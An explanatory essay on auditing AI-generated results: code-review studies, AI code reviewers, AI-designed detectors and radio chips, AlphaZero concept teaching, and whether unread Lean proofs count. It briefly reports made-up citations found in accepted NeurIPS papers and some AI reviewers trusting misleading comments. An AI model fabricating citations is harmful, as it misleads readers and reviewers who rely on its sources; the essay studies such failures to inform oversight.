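In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) had 35 students, academics and professional developers write one short Java method themselves, produce a second with a chatbot and read only the description of a third. The experimenter then planted four or five bugs in each method, for example by changing a plus to a minus, and asked participants to find them. They found 88.5% of the bugs in code they had written, 80% in code they had made with the chatbot and 66.9% in the code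 they had never seen. On average they spent about two minutes on their own code, two and a half on the chatbot's and four on the unfamiliar code.

Participants therefore understood the chatbot's code less well than code they had written themselves, but much better than a newcomer would. Using the chatbot also saved them about ten minutes of programming, while they spent only about half a minute longer looking for bugs. For tasks this small, the programmer benefits overall. The benefit may be smaller in a large system, where nobody can reread everything, and in code review the programmer saves the time while somebody else does the checking. Ten participants said they had checked the chatbot's code only superficially, and one explained that once the tests had passed, any problem was one "for my future self."

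This experiment does not show whether AI-written code is harder to read than human-written code. The unfamiliar method came from a human-written library in one task and from a language model in the other two, and the results don't separate the two sources. One participant said that human-written code is usually easier to understand and cited the unfamiliar method as an example, but a language model had written it.

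According to Oertel and colleagues, Balepur and others had 54 students build a website with either a chatbot or a coding agent, which does more of the work by itself. The agent users scored substantially lower on questions about what was in their code and what it was for. Reviewers need authors to answer these questions, and developers increasingly use agents.

To test whether reviewers treat code differently when they believe AI wrote it, Khojah and colleagues tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners as they reviewed human-written code, some of it falsely labelled as AI-written. Participants looked at the labelled code for longer, up to 60% longer when it was complex. But the distance their eyes jumped between stops, a rough measure of how closely someone reads, did not change. The study did not score how many faults participants found, so it is unclear whether the extra time helped.

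In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) showed 447 Microsoft engineers the same four pieces of code with different information about the author. Engineers rated the code and its author about the same whether or not the author had disclosed using AI, but rated both lower when the author was described as junior. Nearly all of these engineers use AI themselves, and some may not have noticed the disclosure, which was part of a short message above the code.

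The complexity of code may matter more to reviewers than whether it is labeled as AI-written. In an experiment by Singh and others, which Rahman and colleagues describe, 385 developers decided whether to accept proposed revisions. The AI label had no clear effect, but developers accepted more of the incorrect revisions when the code was complex. If AI-written code takes more effort to review, its size, its complexity or the lack of an informed author is therefore a more likely reason than prejudice against AI.

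Some evidence suggests that AI-written code itself is no harder to work with. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) compared more than 500,000 samples and found the AI-written ones generally simpler and more repetitive. They also contained more unused parts and more high-risk security flaws, though newer models may differ. In *Echoes of AI*, a controlled experiment by Borg and others (cited by He et al.), developers extended code that somebody else had written with or without AI help. The experiment found no maintenance penalty for the code written with AI.

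### Remedies and the evidence for them

Keeping changes small is old advice in software, and AI makes it easier to ignore. Reviewers in the survey by Newman and colleagues complained about size more than any other problem in the table, and the experiment by Singh and others supports them to the extent that larger changes are more complex. Automated reviewers also miss more bugs in large changes. Yet only 18% of survey respondents had seen a team block pull requests above a certain size or complexity, and 11% named this among their two most helpful remedies. Splitting a change can also make it harder to spot a fault in how two parts work together, because the fault may not be visible in either part alone. None of these studies tested whether splitting AI-written changes helps reviewers catch more bugs.

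Respondents most often called it helpful for authors to review their own pull requests before asking anyone else to (27%), followed by giving reviewers more context on the author's intent (26%). An author who has read the code can explain it. One manager asks the team to submit a plan with each change, explaining the design and why they chose it. The prompt that produced the code can also help. In the eye-tracking experiment, 14 of the 32 participants used it, either as a requirement to check the code against or as background. A prompt records what a person asked for, whereas a description the model writes afterwards may only restate the code. These are reports of helpfulness, and nobody measured whether stated intent made reviews faster or more accurate.

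When AI writes both the code and its tests, the tests can repeat the code's mistakes. Suppose a model wrongly converts a difference of 10 degrees Celsius to 283.15 kelvins. Its function will return 283.15 and its test will check for 283.15, so the test will pass. The reviewers that Rahman and colleagues surveyed were less inclined to accept test coverage as sufficient evidence for AI-written code than for human-written code. Reading the tests is a sensible response, but people may not be good at it. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) tested whether programmers understood short logical statements, written by a language model, about what must be true when a Python function finishes. The programmers often misjudged the statements and were too confident in their answers. Auditing a formal proof takes the same skill, because someone has to read the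 statement being proved.

The best measurements are of AI reviewers. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, collected bugs that people had found and fixed in real projects, traced each one to the pull request that introduced it, and asked AI agents to review that pull request without telling them it contained a bug. On open-source projects, the best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, identified 71.9% of the bugs when limited to its five most serious comments on each pull request. Opus 4.6 had identified 47.7% about five months earlier, and newer models probably do better still.

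The best agent found 79.6% of the benchmark's bugs that human reviewers had caught before the merge, and 64.2% of those that had got past the original reviewers. An AI reviewer would have caught many faults that people missed. But the benchmark contains only bugs that somebody eventually found, and its main score does not count false alarms. Results were up to 25.5% worse on a company's private code, partly because spotting those bugs more often required knowledge of the wider project. Some agents also trusted misleading descriptions or comments, so a wrong comment like the one about Fahrenheit could mislead an AI reviewer as well as a person.

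Finding bugs without a human is a different task from helping a human reviewer find them. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which expert developers were given AI-generated reviews. The experts found additional minor problems but no additional serious ones, and they saved no time. The AI's comments had drawn their attention to the places it mentioned. The study may have used weaker models than the benchmark's best, but better comments could still draw attention away from whatever they leave out.

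Reviewers themselves are more positive. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 78% said that AI had improved the quality of their reviews and 68% that it had made them faster. Yet those who used AI for review reported slightly more trouble keeping up with the volume of pull requests than those who didn't. This suggests that AI reviewers have not removed the bottleneck, though it doesn't show that they are useless, since heavy workloads probably lead people to use AI. After relying on AI, 46% of respondents worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient.

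## Scientific results that work before anyone can explain them

Some AI results in science and engineering give an auditor nothing to read in the way a reviewer reads code. For example, a program that designs part of a radio chip may produce only a pattern of metal, with no reasoning attached. A proof checker cannot certify the pattern, because whether it works depends on physics as well as logic. Instead, engineers simulate the design, build it and measure it, and other laboratories can repeat the measurements. All of this can succeed without anyone understanding why the design works. Similarly, doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before pharmacologists worked out, in 1971, how it relieves pain.

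### Gravitational-wave detectors

LIGO, the American observatory that first detected gravitational waves, sends laser light down two arms at right angles, each four kilometres long. A passing wave stretches one arm very slightly and shortens the other, which changes how the returning beams combine. Physicists have refined this layout for decades, but it is one of many. Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023), in *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, estimate that one laser, two light sensors and ten mirrors or beam splitters can be arranged in more than 100 million ways, not counting the choice of distances and reflectivities.

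To search possible detector designs, the researchers simulated a grid of mirrors and beam splitters with adjustable settings. Setting a mirror to let all the light through effectively removes it, so changing the settings can also change the layout. A three-by-three grid has up to 187 settings. The program Urania started from thousands of initial combinations of settings and adjusted each to maximise the detector's sensitivity, while penalising laser power that would damage the optics or overwhelm the sensors. Urania is a numerical optimiser, not a language model, so it leaves no reasoning trace.

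Krenn and colleagues used LIGO Voyager, a design for a future detector, as their baseline and tuned more than 50 of its settings for each target. Urania found more than 50 designs that beat the tuned baseline.

| Target | Frequencies | Largest gain in sensitivity over tuned Voyager |
|---|---|---|
| General purpose | 20–5,000 Hz | 4.2 times |
| Mergers of very early black holes | 10–30 Hz | 2.2 times |
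| Supernovae | 200–1,000 Hz | 4.0 times |
| Aftermath of neutron-star mergers | 800–3,000 Hz | 5.3 times |

Average gains can be much smaller than these. The average was 1.6 for supernovae and 4.1 for neutron-star mergers. A detector with 4.1 times the range covers about 69 times the volume of space, so it should record about 69 times as many events.

In LIGO, a single laser shines on a beam splitter at the corner, which divides the light between the arms. In most of the new designs that the researchers examined, two lasers instead feed the arms from the side through highly reflective mirrors, and the beams meet at the corner. If the lasers are exactly half a cycle out of step, the laser light has opposite signs at the corner's two exits, but the signal from the gravitational wave has the same sign at both. A mirror across one exit then makes the laser light cancel and the signal add up at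 the other. The general-purpose design needs two 36-watt lasers, while Voyager uses one 152-watt laser. Keeping two separate lasers in step may be beyond current technology, so Krenn and colleagues suggest splitting the light of a single laser instead.

### How far physicists could explain them

Urania's raw designs are too complicated to understand or build, so a program simplified them. It tried making each optical element either fully transparent or as reflective as possible, and kept the change if sensitivity barely dropped. This usually removed most of the lasers. The researchers then simplified three designs further by hand and worked out how they operate.

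The supernova design sends the signal through a small cavity between mirrors that weigh only 10 grams each. Light pushes these mirrors back and forth, and their motion strengthens the signal. To test this explanation, the researchers repeated the simulation with infinitely heavy mirrors, which light cannot move. By comparison, the moving mirrors amplified the signal about a thousandfold but added only a little noise. Physicists already knew a simpler form of this effect, called an optical spring, and Krenn and colleagues describe the new design as a generalisation of it.

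The neutron-star design was the least intuitive of the three. To make it simple enough to explain, the researchers accepted half the sensitivity of Urania's original design, so their explanation covers only the simplified version. They published the other designs in an online collection, the Gravitational Wave Detector Zoo, hoping that other physicists would find new ideas in them.

The evidence that any of these detectors would work comes from simulation, which was wrong or incomplete in two ways. First, Urania had to calculate sensitivity at 100 frequencies across each target range because, with fewer, it found designs with very narrow resonances at exactly the frequencies being tested. Such a detector would score highly but miss most real signals. Second, after simplifying the designs, the researchers calculated the noise from thermal motion in the mirror coatings and found it unacceptably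 high in those with very short cavities. They had to optimise these designs again with a minimum length of 5 metres instead of 10 centimetres. Even then, the general-purpose design needs better coatings to achieve its full gain at low frequencies.

### Radio chips that look like QR codes

Radio chips are much easier to test because engineers can make one and measure it. The chips in phones and car radar contain small metal structures that guide signals between transistors and antennas. Engineers normally pick a familiar arrangement of parts, such as coils and transmission lines, and adjust the dimensions. Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton instead searches among almost arbitrary metal shapes.

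Simulating the electromagnetic fields of every candidate shape would take far too long. *Deep-Learning-Based Inverse-Designed Millimeter-Wave Passives and Power Amplifiers* (2023) describes a neural network trained to predict a shape's scattering parameters, which measure how much of a signal each connection reflects and how much it passes to the others. The search could then use these predictions to look for a shape with the parameters the designers wanted.

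They used it to design the output network of an amplifier meant to work from 30 to 100 gigahertz. This network has to carry power from the transistors to the load with little loss over the whole range. The amplifier delivered about 47 to 89 milliwatts from 30 to 94 gigahertz, with an efficiency of 16% to 24.7%, and could transmit several gigabits per second.

*AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones* (Toohey, 2026) quotes an article in which Sengupta said the layout of one such amplifier "looked more like an arbitrary pattern or perhaps a QR code." A newer model from the group takes about six minutes to produce a structure ready for manufacture. Toohey reports that the prototypes beat the best silicon circuits on bandwidth, power and efficiency. The trade magazine Electronics For You more cautiously describes the layouts as matching, and sometimes outperforming, the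 work of experienced engineers.

Engineers can only partly explain these layouts. An engineer can say what each coil or line in a conventional layout is for, but in an arbitrary pattern the fields of all the parts interact and no part has an obvious function. Zhou, Bannister and colleagues (2026), in *Deep-Learning-Based Pixelated Microwave Filter Design and Characterization*, measured the electric fields on filters that a similar method had designed. Some of the field patterns resembled those of coupled transmission lines or stubs (short dead-end branches), which engineers use deliberately. The filters may therefore work in familiar ways despite their unfamiliar shapes, but an engineer cannot tell from the resemblance what would happen if part of the pattern were missing. A group at the University of Southern California has also made chips with AI-designed shapes but, according to Gruet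 (2026) in *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before*, cannot explain why the shapes work.

Electronics For You reports that the Princeton system also lets engineers choose between the best performance and a more conventional layout that is easier to analyse and debug. The conventional layout may sacrifice little performance, since many different layouts can have nearly the same response, as *K-TRAIL* (2026) points out in describing another design method.

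### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to extract new chess ideas from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, and teach them to people. They began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one considerably stronger than the other, preferred different moves. For each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with lines it had considered and rejected.

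AlphaZero's network represents a position as a long list of numbers, z. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction v in the space of these lists, and that v · z measures how strongly the concept is present. They then looked for the simplest direction that separates the chosen line from the rejected ones:

```
minimise    |v₁| + |v₂| + … + |vₙ|

such that   v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t)   at every step t

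z⁺(t) = the network's numbers at step t of the chosen line
z⁻(t) = the same for a rejected line
```

If AlphaZero chose the line to avoid something, the inequality is reversed.

Many of the directions found this way represented concepts that people already knew or that applied to only one position. To filter them, the researchers trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated a concept, then tested whether it chose AlphaZero's moves in new positions of the same type. They compared it with the same version trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts. A second filter kept only concepts that AlphaZero's games could account for better than human games could. It removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 original concepts.

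Four grandmasters took part, three of them rated between 2700 and 2800, close to the top of world chess. They solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's analysis of those puzzles, then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
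| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

Each test had 12 or 16 puzzles, so these percentages correspond to 13 correct answers out of 52 before and 24 out of 52 after.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square, e3. AlphaZero first moves it to g5, which provokes Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreats to e3. The detour leaves Black's king slightly exposed, which in one line lets White sacrifice the queen profitably a few moves later. After seeing the analysis, the grandmaster called the detour clever. The same player's score on this concept rose from zero out of four to two out of four.

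The training did not convey another concept, which involved gaining space while behind in material, sometimes at the expense of the king's safety. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the training but not in a later puzzle. Schut and colleagues also noticed that players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose a different one, perhaps out of habit.

The experiment is good evidence that top players can learn some unfamiliar machine knowledge from a few examples, without any explanation in words, but weaker evidence that they learned those particular concepts. The later puzzles may have been easier, and no comparison group of players studied random positions, as one of the student networks did, so players might have learned only to expect unusual moves. Teaching is also easier in chess than in most of science. AlphaZero is known to be far stronger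 than any person, so its moves can serve as an answer key, which a physicist studying a new theory from an AI system does not have.

### When a test can replace an audit

For the amplifier, testing the output is an adequate substitute for auditing the reasoning. Its job is easy to state and measure. Its makers can test it over its full operating frequency range, test each copy before selling it, and replace any that fail. A buyer doesn't need an explanation of why it works, though one would help with the next design.

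Rare failures are harder to rule out. If a device fails in a share p of its uses, the chance that it passes n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5% when p is 3/n. A thousand tests without a failure are good evidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3%, but showing that it is below one in a million would take about three million tests. That is feasible for a chip that can run many tests a second, but not for a drug or a bridge. For those, doctors and engineers also rely on knowing how failures happen, because this tells them which few cases to test.

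Passing a test is also weak evidence of how hardware or software will behave under untested conditions. The detectors with narrow resonances would have passed at every tested frequency, and the researchers found the thermal noise only because they knew enough physics to look for it. An amplifier that works in the laboratory may fail in a hot car. An engineer can often predict which dimension of a conventional layout will matter most as the metal expands, but the only safe way to assess an arbitrary pattern is to measure it at every temperature at which it might be used. Someone therefore has to check that the tests are adequate, even if nobody checks the design.

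Claims about causes need a different kind of test. Suppose an AI system analyses hospital records and concludes that a drug speeds recovery. It accurately predicts new patients' recovery times, and patients on the drug do recover sooner. The conclusion could still be false if doctors give the drug mainly to people with mild illness, and more predictions would not reveal this. An auditor would have to examine how the analysis accounted for severity of illness, or doctors could assign the drug at random and compare the results. A good trial would show whether the drug works even if nobody could follow the original analysis. The simulation with infinitely heavy mirrors was a similar test, since the researchers changed the supposed cause and observed the effect.

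### AI-written research papers

Many research papers make claims that nobody can test so directly, so reviewers have to examine the reasoning. There is much less evidence on how well they do this with AI-written work than there is for mathematics or code, and most of it concerns errors that are easy to recognise. The AI-detection company GPTZero analysed 4,841 papers that the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had accepted in 2025. It found at least 100 made-up citations across 51 of them, about 1%, although at least three reviewers had evaluated each paper, The Decoder reports. GPTZero sells tools for finding such errors, but a person checked each citation that its software flagged, according to Fortune (2026).

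A reviewer can check a citation in a minute by searching for it, so these reviewers probably did not search for the made-up ones. This does not show how often they miss a faulty analysis, which takes much longer to check. A made-up citation also does not prove that AI did the research or that the results are wrong.

AI can do some of the checking. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used a checker based on GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes in published AI research papers, and experts reviewed 316 of the mistakes it flagged. The checker could propose a correct fix for 75.8% of the mistakes it identified. The study did not focus on AI-written papers. Also, a checker that finds wrong formulas may not detect that a study cannot support its conclusion.

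Reviewers at these conferences were already short of time. Submissions to ICLR, another machine-learning conference, grew from 1,013 in 2018 to 19,619 in 2026. Scientific American reports that the AI Scientist system wrote a passable machine-learning paper within 15 hours for about $140, whereas a graduate student might need a semester to produce a first accepted workshop paper. Neither figure includes an expert's time to check the result, and one day of a specialist's work would probably cost more than $140.

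## Whether a result must be understood as well as checked

Long before AI wrote any proofs, mathematicians argued about correct proofs that nobody could read. Some think a proof hardly counts as one if people cannot follow it, while others think a sound check is enough. They often disagree because they have different ideas about what is lost when nobody can follow a proof. The result might be less certain or less useful, or it might be just as certain and useful but worth less to people who study mathematics.

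### Computer proofs before AI

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which states that any flat map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring regions have different colours. They reduced the problem to more than 1,400 cases, which took over 1,000 hours of computer time to check. In 1998 Thomas Hales proved Kepler's conjecture that no arrangement of equal spheres fills more than about 74% of space. Twelve referees worked on the proof for about four years. They reported that they were 99% certain the proof was correct but could not check all the computer calculations.

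The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem asks whether the positive whole numbers can each be coloured red or blue so that a, b and c are never all the same colour when a² + b² = c². In 2016 Marijn Heule and two colleagues showed that the numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be coloured this way, but the numbers from 1 to 7,825 cannot. Their proof took up 200 terabytes.

| Result | Work for the computer | Simpler version | Formal check |
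|---|---|---|---|
| Four-colour theorem | More than 1,400 cases | 633 cases in 1997, still by computer | 2005 |
| Kepler conjecture | About 100,000 optimisation problems | Reorganised for the formal check, still by computer | 2014 |
| Boolean Pythagorean triples | 200 terabytes of proof | None known | By 2018 |

Formal checking removed any serious doubt about the three results, but nobody has found a proof of any of them that a person could check by hand, even after fifty years in the case of the four-colour theorem.

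Making sure that a proof is correct now takes much less work. Hales (2026) reports in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture took about 20 work-years, whereas AI generated the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Cosme Llópez (2026) points out in *A Software Infrastructure Proposal for Mathematical Research with AI Agents* that the work needed to decide whether a formal statement has the intended meaning, and to understand what the proof has established, is not falling at the same rate.

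### Proof as a message

The best-known case for understanding comes from a computer science paper, *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979), which argues against formal proofs that software meets its specification. The paper describes a mathematical proof as a message. A mathematician tells colleagues about a new proof and writes it up if they find it interesting and believable. Referees read it, then a wider audience. Readers restate the argument in their own terms, generalise it, use it in other proofs and connect it to other fields. Any of these steps can expose an error, and the theorem becomes more believable as it survives them. The paper argues that a formal verification goes through none of this because nobody can bear to read it, so people can only accept it blindly or reject it.

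Their own examples show that the process can be slow. Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem in 1879, and Percy Heawood found the flaw in it eleven years later. American and Japanese topologists reached contradictory results about the same object and exchanged proofs, but neither group could find a mistake in the other's. The Japanese group went back to its work only after a third proof agreed with the American one. A kernel would have rejected Kempe's proof at the faulty step, and it would also have rejected whichever of the topologists' proofs was wrong.

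De Millo and colleagues also predicted that an automatic verifier would never print "VERIFIED" for a real program, because anything so large and complex is imperfect. Leslie Lamport replied in a *Letter to the Editor* the same year that they had made excellent observations but judged verification by its most naive supporters. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, a response to OpenAI's release of 722 papers, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) extend the prediction to mathematics, expecting provers always to report failure on truly interesting theorems. This is wrong, since kernels have accepted proofs of the four-colour theorem, the Kepler conjecture, Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann hypothesis. The rest of their argument does not depend on the prediction, because they maintain that an unreadable proof does not function as a proof even if every check succeeds.

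### Whether an unread result is less certain

A science communicator joked that nobody can check a 250,000-page proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In *When science communicators spread misinformation*, the blogger sunshowers (2026) replied that Lean exists to separate a proof's validity from anyone's understanding of it. DeMillo and Lipton think using Lean only moves the trust elsewhere. They say a mathematician who accepts a Lean proof has to trust the model that wrote it, the translation into Lean, the kernel, the compiler that built the kernel and the operating system underneath.

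The list of things that must be trusted is too long. Nobody has to trust the model, because the kernel checks the finished proof regardless of how it was produced. A bad translation can change the theorem, but it cannot make an invalid step valid. The kernel and the software beneath it must still be trusted, as the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture showed in July 2026. Independent checkers on different machines reduce the risk of error but don't eliminate it. That risk should be compared with the risk of relying on human readers, who also make mistakes. Nobody has measured how often referees miss errors in proofs of this length, but referees spent years on one such proof, of the Kepler conjecture, and still could not certify it.

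DeMillo and Lipton also warn of a "Single Point of Collapse". Because a contradiction implies every statement, one false theorem in a shared library could make everything built on it worthless. The warning holds for a false theorem that gets in through a kernel bug or a bad axiom, but once developers have fixed the bug, they can rerun the whole library and find out which proofs fail. A human community that has relied on a false lemma has to trace the damage by hand.

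In *The Shape of Math To Come*, Kontorovich (2025) imagines an AI system that writes 100 papers a day, 99 of them correct. He would not rely on it, because finding the wrong one would mean reading all 100. He would gladly use a system that produced only ten papers a year if each came with a formal proof. His own field, analytic number theory, has long arguments in which a single wrong minus sign can ruin the main result. But he would also need to be able to read the formal statements well enough to know that they express what he wants.

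Two objections concern a person's reasons for believing a theorem. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, value proofs that people can share, because each reader can in principle check them without taking anyone's word. Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, believes theorems that Lean has verified but calls this "basically an appeal to authority" in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), on the blog Proofs and Prompts. He describes deduction as a dialogue between a prover and a sceptic who believes nothing until compelled to. Lean automates the sceptic's role, but Friedman finds its certificate an unsatisfying substitute for having his own doubts and seeing them resolved.

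This objection counts against the claim that a kernel frees people from trusting others. Most mathematicians who accept a Lean proof have not studied the kernel, and take the word of those who have. But an appeal to authority can be well founded. Anyone with enough computing power can rerun the check, which they can't do with an expert's opinion. Being personally convinced is also no guarantee, since Kempe's flawed proof convinced its readers for eleven years. The objection shows that belief in a checked result is second-hand, but not that it is less likely to be true.

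### Unread proofs of the wrong statement

An unread proof does make a result less certain if the formal statement might be wrong. Kontorovich gives an example, which in ordinary notation is:

```
For every real number ε > 0,
there is a natural number N such that 1/N < ε.
```

This is meant to express that 1/N becomes as small as anyone likes when N is large enough. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number and defines 1/0 as 0, so N = 0 works for every ε. The kernel accepts the proof, even though it has nothing to do with large numbers. The problem is easy to miss from the statement alone, but a reader who sees "choose N = 0" in the proof knows at once that something has gone wrong.

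For centuries, mathematicians have found bad definitions by reading proofs. Leonhard Euler stated in 1750 that a solid with flat faces satisfies V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. For a cube, 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But as DeMillo and Lipton point out, a solid shaped like a picture frame gives 0, and a cube with a hollow inside gives 4. Mathematicians needed about a century of counterexamples and argument to settle which solids the theorem covers. A proof assistant's kernel would not have helped settle this, because it only checks whether a proof follows from the definitions it is given.

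The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture has a subtler case. According to Kallel and El Louadi, the project proved that the density of a packing within a ball of radius r is at most

```
π/√18 + c/r
```

where the constant c may differ from one packing to another, although the intended statement has one constant for all packings. The mismatch seems harmless for the usual form of the conjecture, because for any single packing c/r shrinks to zero as r grows. But a person had to notice the difference and work out whether it mattered.

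Software can catch some bad statements without anyone reading a proof. When Kontorovich gave lemmas to AlphaProof, a theorem-proving system from Google DeepMind, it tried to disprove each one as well as prove it. It disproved "embarrassingly many", usually because he had forgotten an assumption. This method does not catch statements like the example above, which are true for a trivial reason.

Christian Szegedy, a computer scientist who works on automatic formalization, told Kontorovich that wrong statements do not matter much because mathematics corrects itself. Anyone who tried to use the faulty statement to prove that 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on approach zero would get stuck, find the mistake and repair it. If nobody used the statement, the mistake would do no harm. De Millo and colleagues described much the same process in 1979, in which use makes a theorem believable, but here a kernel does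 some of the checking and nobody has to read the original proof.

Szegedy's reply is reasonable for a library of lemmas, but it fails for a result that people act on directly. A company might formally prove that its payment system is secure but define "secure" too loosely. Nobody derives further theorems from that proof, so nobody gets stuck, and the first person to find the mistake may be an attacker. Kontorovich does not accept the reply either, and holds himself responsible for every formal statement he uses, whoever or whatever wrote it.

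### Whether an unread result is less useful

DeMillo and Lipton say the usefulness of an unreadable proof is "effectively zero" if a graduate student can learn nothing from it. In their view, a verified proof conveys a single bit, verified or not, and gives no more insight than the trillionth digit of π.

Knowing only that a result is true can still be useful, as a test for prime numbers shows. The test looks for a witness, a number that can be used to prove that n is not prime. If the generalized Riemann hypothesis is true, every odd n that is not prime has a witness below 2(ln n)². For a number of 300 digits, this means trying fewer than a million candidates. Until November 2026, the hypothesis was unproved, so the guarantee was conditional. The proof released that month covers the original hypothesis and also the generalized one for Dirichlet L-functions, which the test needs. The guarantee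 is therefore now unconditional, and anyone can rely on it without reading the proof. The practical gain is small, because programs already use a faster version that tries random candidates and almost never makes a mistake.

DeMillo and Lipton anticipate this objection and reply that nobody systematically deletes "if" clauses from mathematics, and that an interesting conditional theorem remains valid either way. It does, but a user who needs the guarantee cannot apply the theorem until the condition is known to hold.

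The 1979 paper also contains a counterexample to the later claim. Reverse Cuthill–McKee is an algorithm that rearranges large tables of numbers so computers can process them faster. Programmers knew from years of tests that it was far better than the original version, and they used it long before anyone could prove why. De Millo and colleagues approved of this because they were arguing that software can be useful without a formal proof. By the same reasoning, a theorem can be useful even if its proof is unreadable.

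How much a mathematician loses by not reading a proof depends partly on what they already know. Kontorovich once needed to show that the zeta function has an absolute value of at least 1 near s = 1. This follows easily because the function grows without limit there, but writing it out in Lean is tedious. AlphaProof found a proof that was barely comprehensible even to an expert, and Kontorovich, who already knew why the lemma was true, accepted it and moved on. In contrast, after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came out, Kevin Buzzard remarked, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*).

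Mathematicians do rely on results whose proofs they have not read, but this custom is less general than defenders of unread proofs sometimes suggest. De Toffoli and Duede concede that people trust one another outside their own expertise. As a graduate student, however, Kontorovich could cite only one result without knowing its proof, the Weil conjectures, which Pierre Deligne had proved. He had to know everything else from the ground up. He still feels responsible for understanding the proof of any theorem he cites, but he would like this to change, because formal statements could let mathematicians use one another's theorems as engineers use standard parts. He is arguing for a new practice, which existing custom only partly supports.

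A proof often contains a method that works on other problems, so people can lose something useful when nobody reads it. Even a wrong proof can be useful. Heawood adapted Kempe's failed proof of the four-colour theorem to show that five colours are enough, and Appel and Haken built on the same ideas. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician David Bessis (2026) describes a theorem of his own that was easy to prove once he had the right definitions. Other people mostly took up the definitions. If an AI system proves a theorem in a form that nobody reads, people cannot use any new method or definition in the proof, although another AI system might be able to.

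### From a first proof to a textbook

Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, places the proof itself at the beginning of a longer pipeline:

1. Somebody finds a proof.
2. People or programs verify it.
3. An author explains it clearly.
4. Other mathematicians digest the result, accept it and use it in their own work.
5. The result enters the textbooks, often with a better proof than the first.

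For a long time, progress at the first stage usually brought progress at the others. Solving a hard problem typically required a new technique, which other people then learned, taught and applied elsewhere. The number of solved problems was therefore a fair measure of progress. Tao expects it to stop being one, because AI companies have strong incentives to maximise that number and AI can raise it without advancing the later stages. Proofs would then pile up, waiting first for verification, then for a readable account, then for referees. There is some sign that the first stage is speeding up. Cosme Llópez cites figures showing that the share of new mathematics preprints disclosing a substantial contribution from AI rose from 1.4% in March 2026 to 14.1% in August.

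Better writing by AI would help with the third stage, but Tao warns that a proof can be too polished. When people write up a proof, the parts they found hard tend to leave traces, such as an apology, an unusually careful lemma or a paragraph clearly rewritten several times. Tao calls this *natural friction*, and it shows readers where to slow down. As a young mathematician, he struggled through Jean Bourgain's difficult papers and came to understand how Bourgain thought. AI-written mathematics often explains trivial steps at length and new ones only briefly. A text is pleasant to read but hard to learn from when its difficult steps look as easy as its routine ones.

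This matters to an auditor as well as to a student, because someone with two hours to check a forty-page argument needs to know which two pages could be wrong. The code reviewers surveyed in 2026 similarly complained that AI removes the untidiness that used to reveal a careless change. Tao supports the claim about mathematics with experience and examples, not measurements. Also, the steps that are difficult for a model may not be the ones where it makes mistakes. Researchers could test the claim by planting errors in polished and unpolished versions of the same proof.

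People may not always be able to explain a certified result later. In *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, Letovsky (2026) suggests searching among equivalent versions of a machine proof for a shorter one that uses familiar concepts. People quickly explained the unit distance disproof, but they have failed for fifty years to do the same for the proof of the four-colour theorem. A readable explanation also needs its own check, as Bastounis and colleagues showed with the Navier–Stokes proof.

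In 1896, mathematicians first proved the prime number theorem, which describes how thinly the primes are spread. About half a century later, Atle Selberg and Paul Erdős found an elementary proof, and DeMillo and Lipton rightly cite the admiration it received as evidence that mathematicians care about more than the first solution. This history is also a reason for patience, because it shows that a theorem can be accepted long before people find the proof they admire most.

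### What matters for oversight

Much of the case for understanding concerns the purpose of mathematics. Tao quotes William Thurston's view that mathematicians succeed when they help people think more clearly about mathematics. Hales cares most that mathematics is consistent and can reliably support science and civilisation. Someone who agrees with Thurston could be certain that the Riemann hypothesis is true and still think most of the work remained to be done. Better proof-checking kernels would not provide the missing understanding, but its absence gives an auditor no reason to doubt the theorem.

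The value to an auditor of understanding a result depends on what the check does not establish. Understanding adds almost nothing to the certainty of the Riemann hypothesis, because experts had vetted the statement beforehand and several kernels accepted the proof. It adds more for a theorem with dozens of new definitions, where reading at least the outline of the proof may reveal that one of them is empty or too loose. It matters more still for most software and science, where there is no kernel to check the result and knowing why something works is often the best guide to the conditions under which it will fail.

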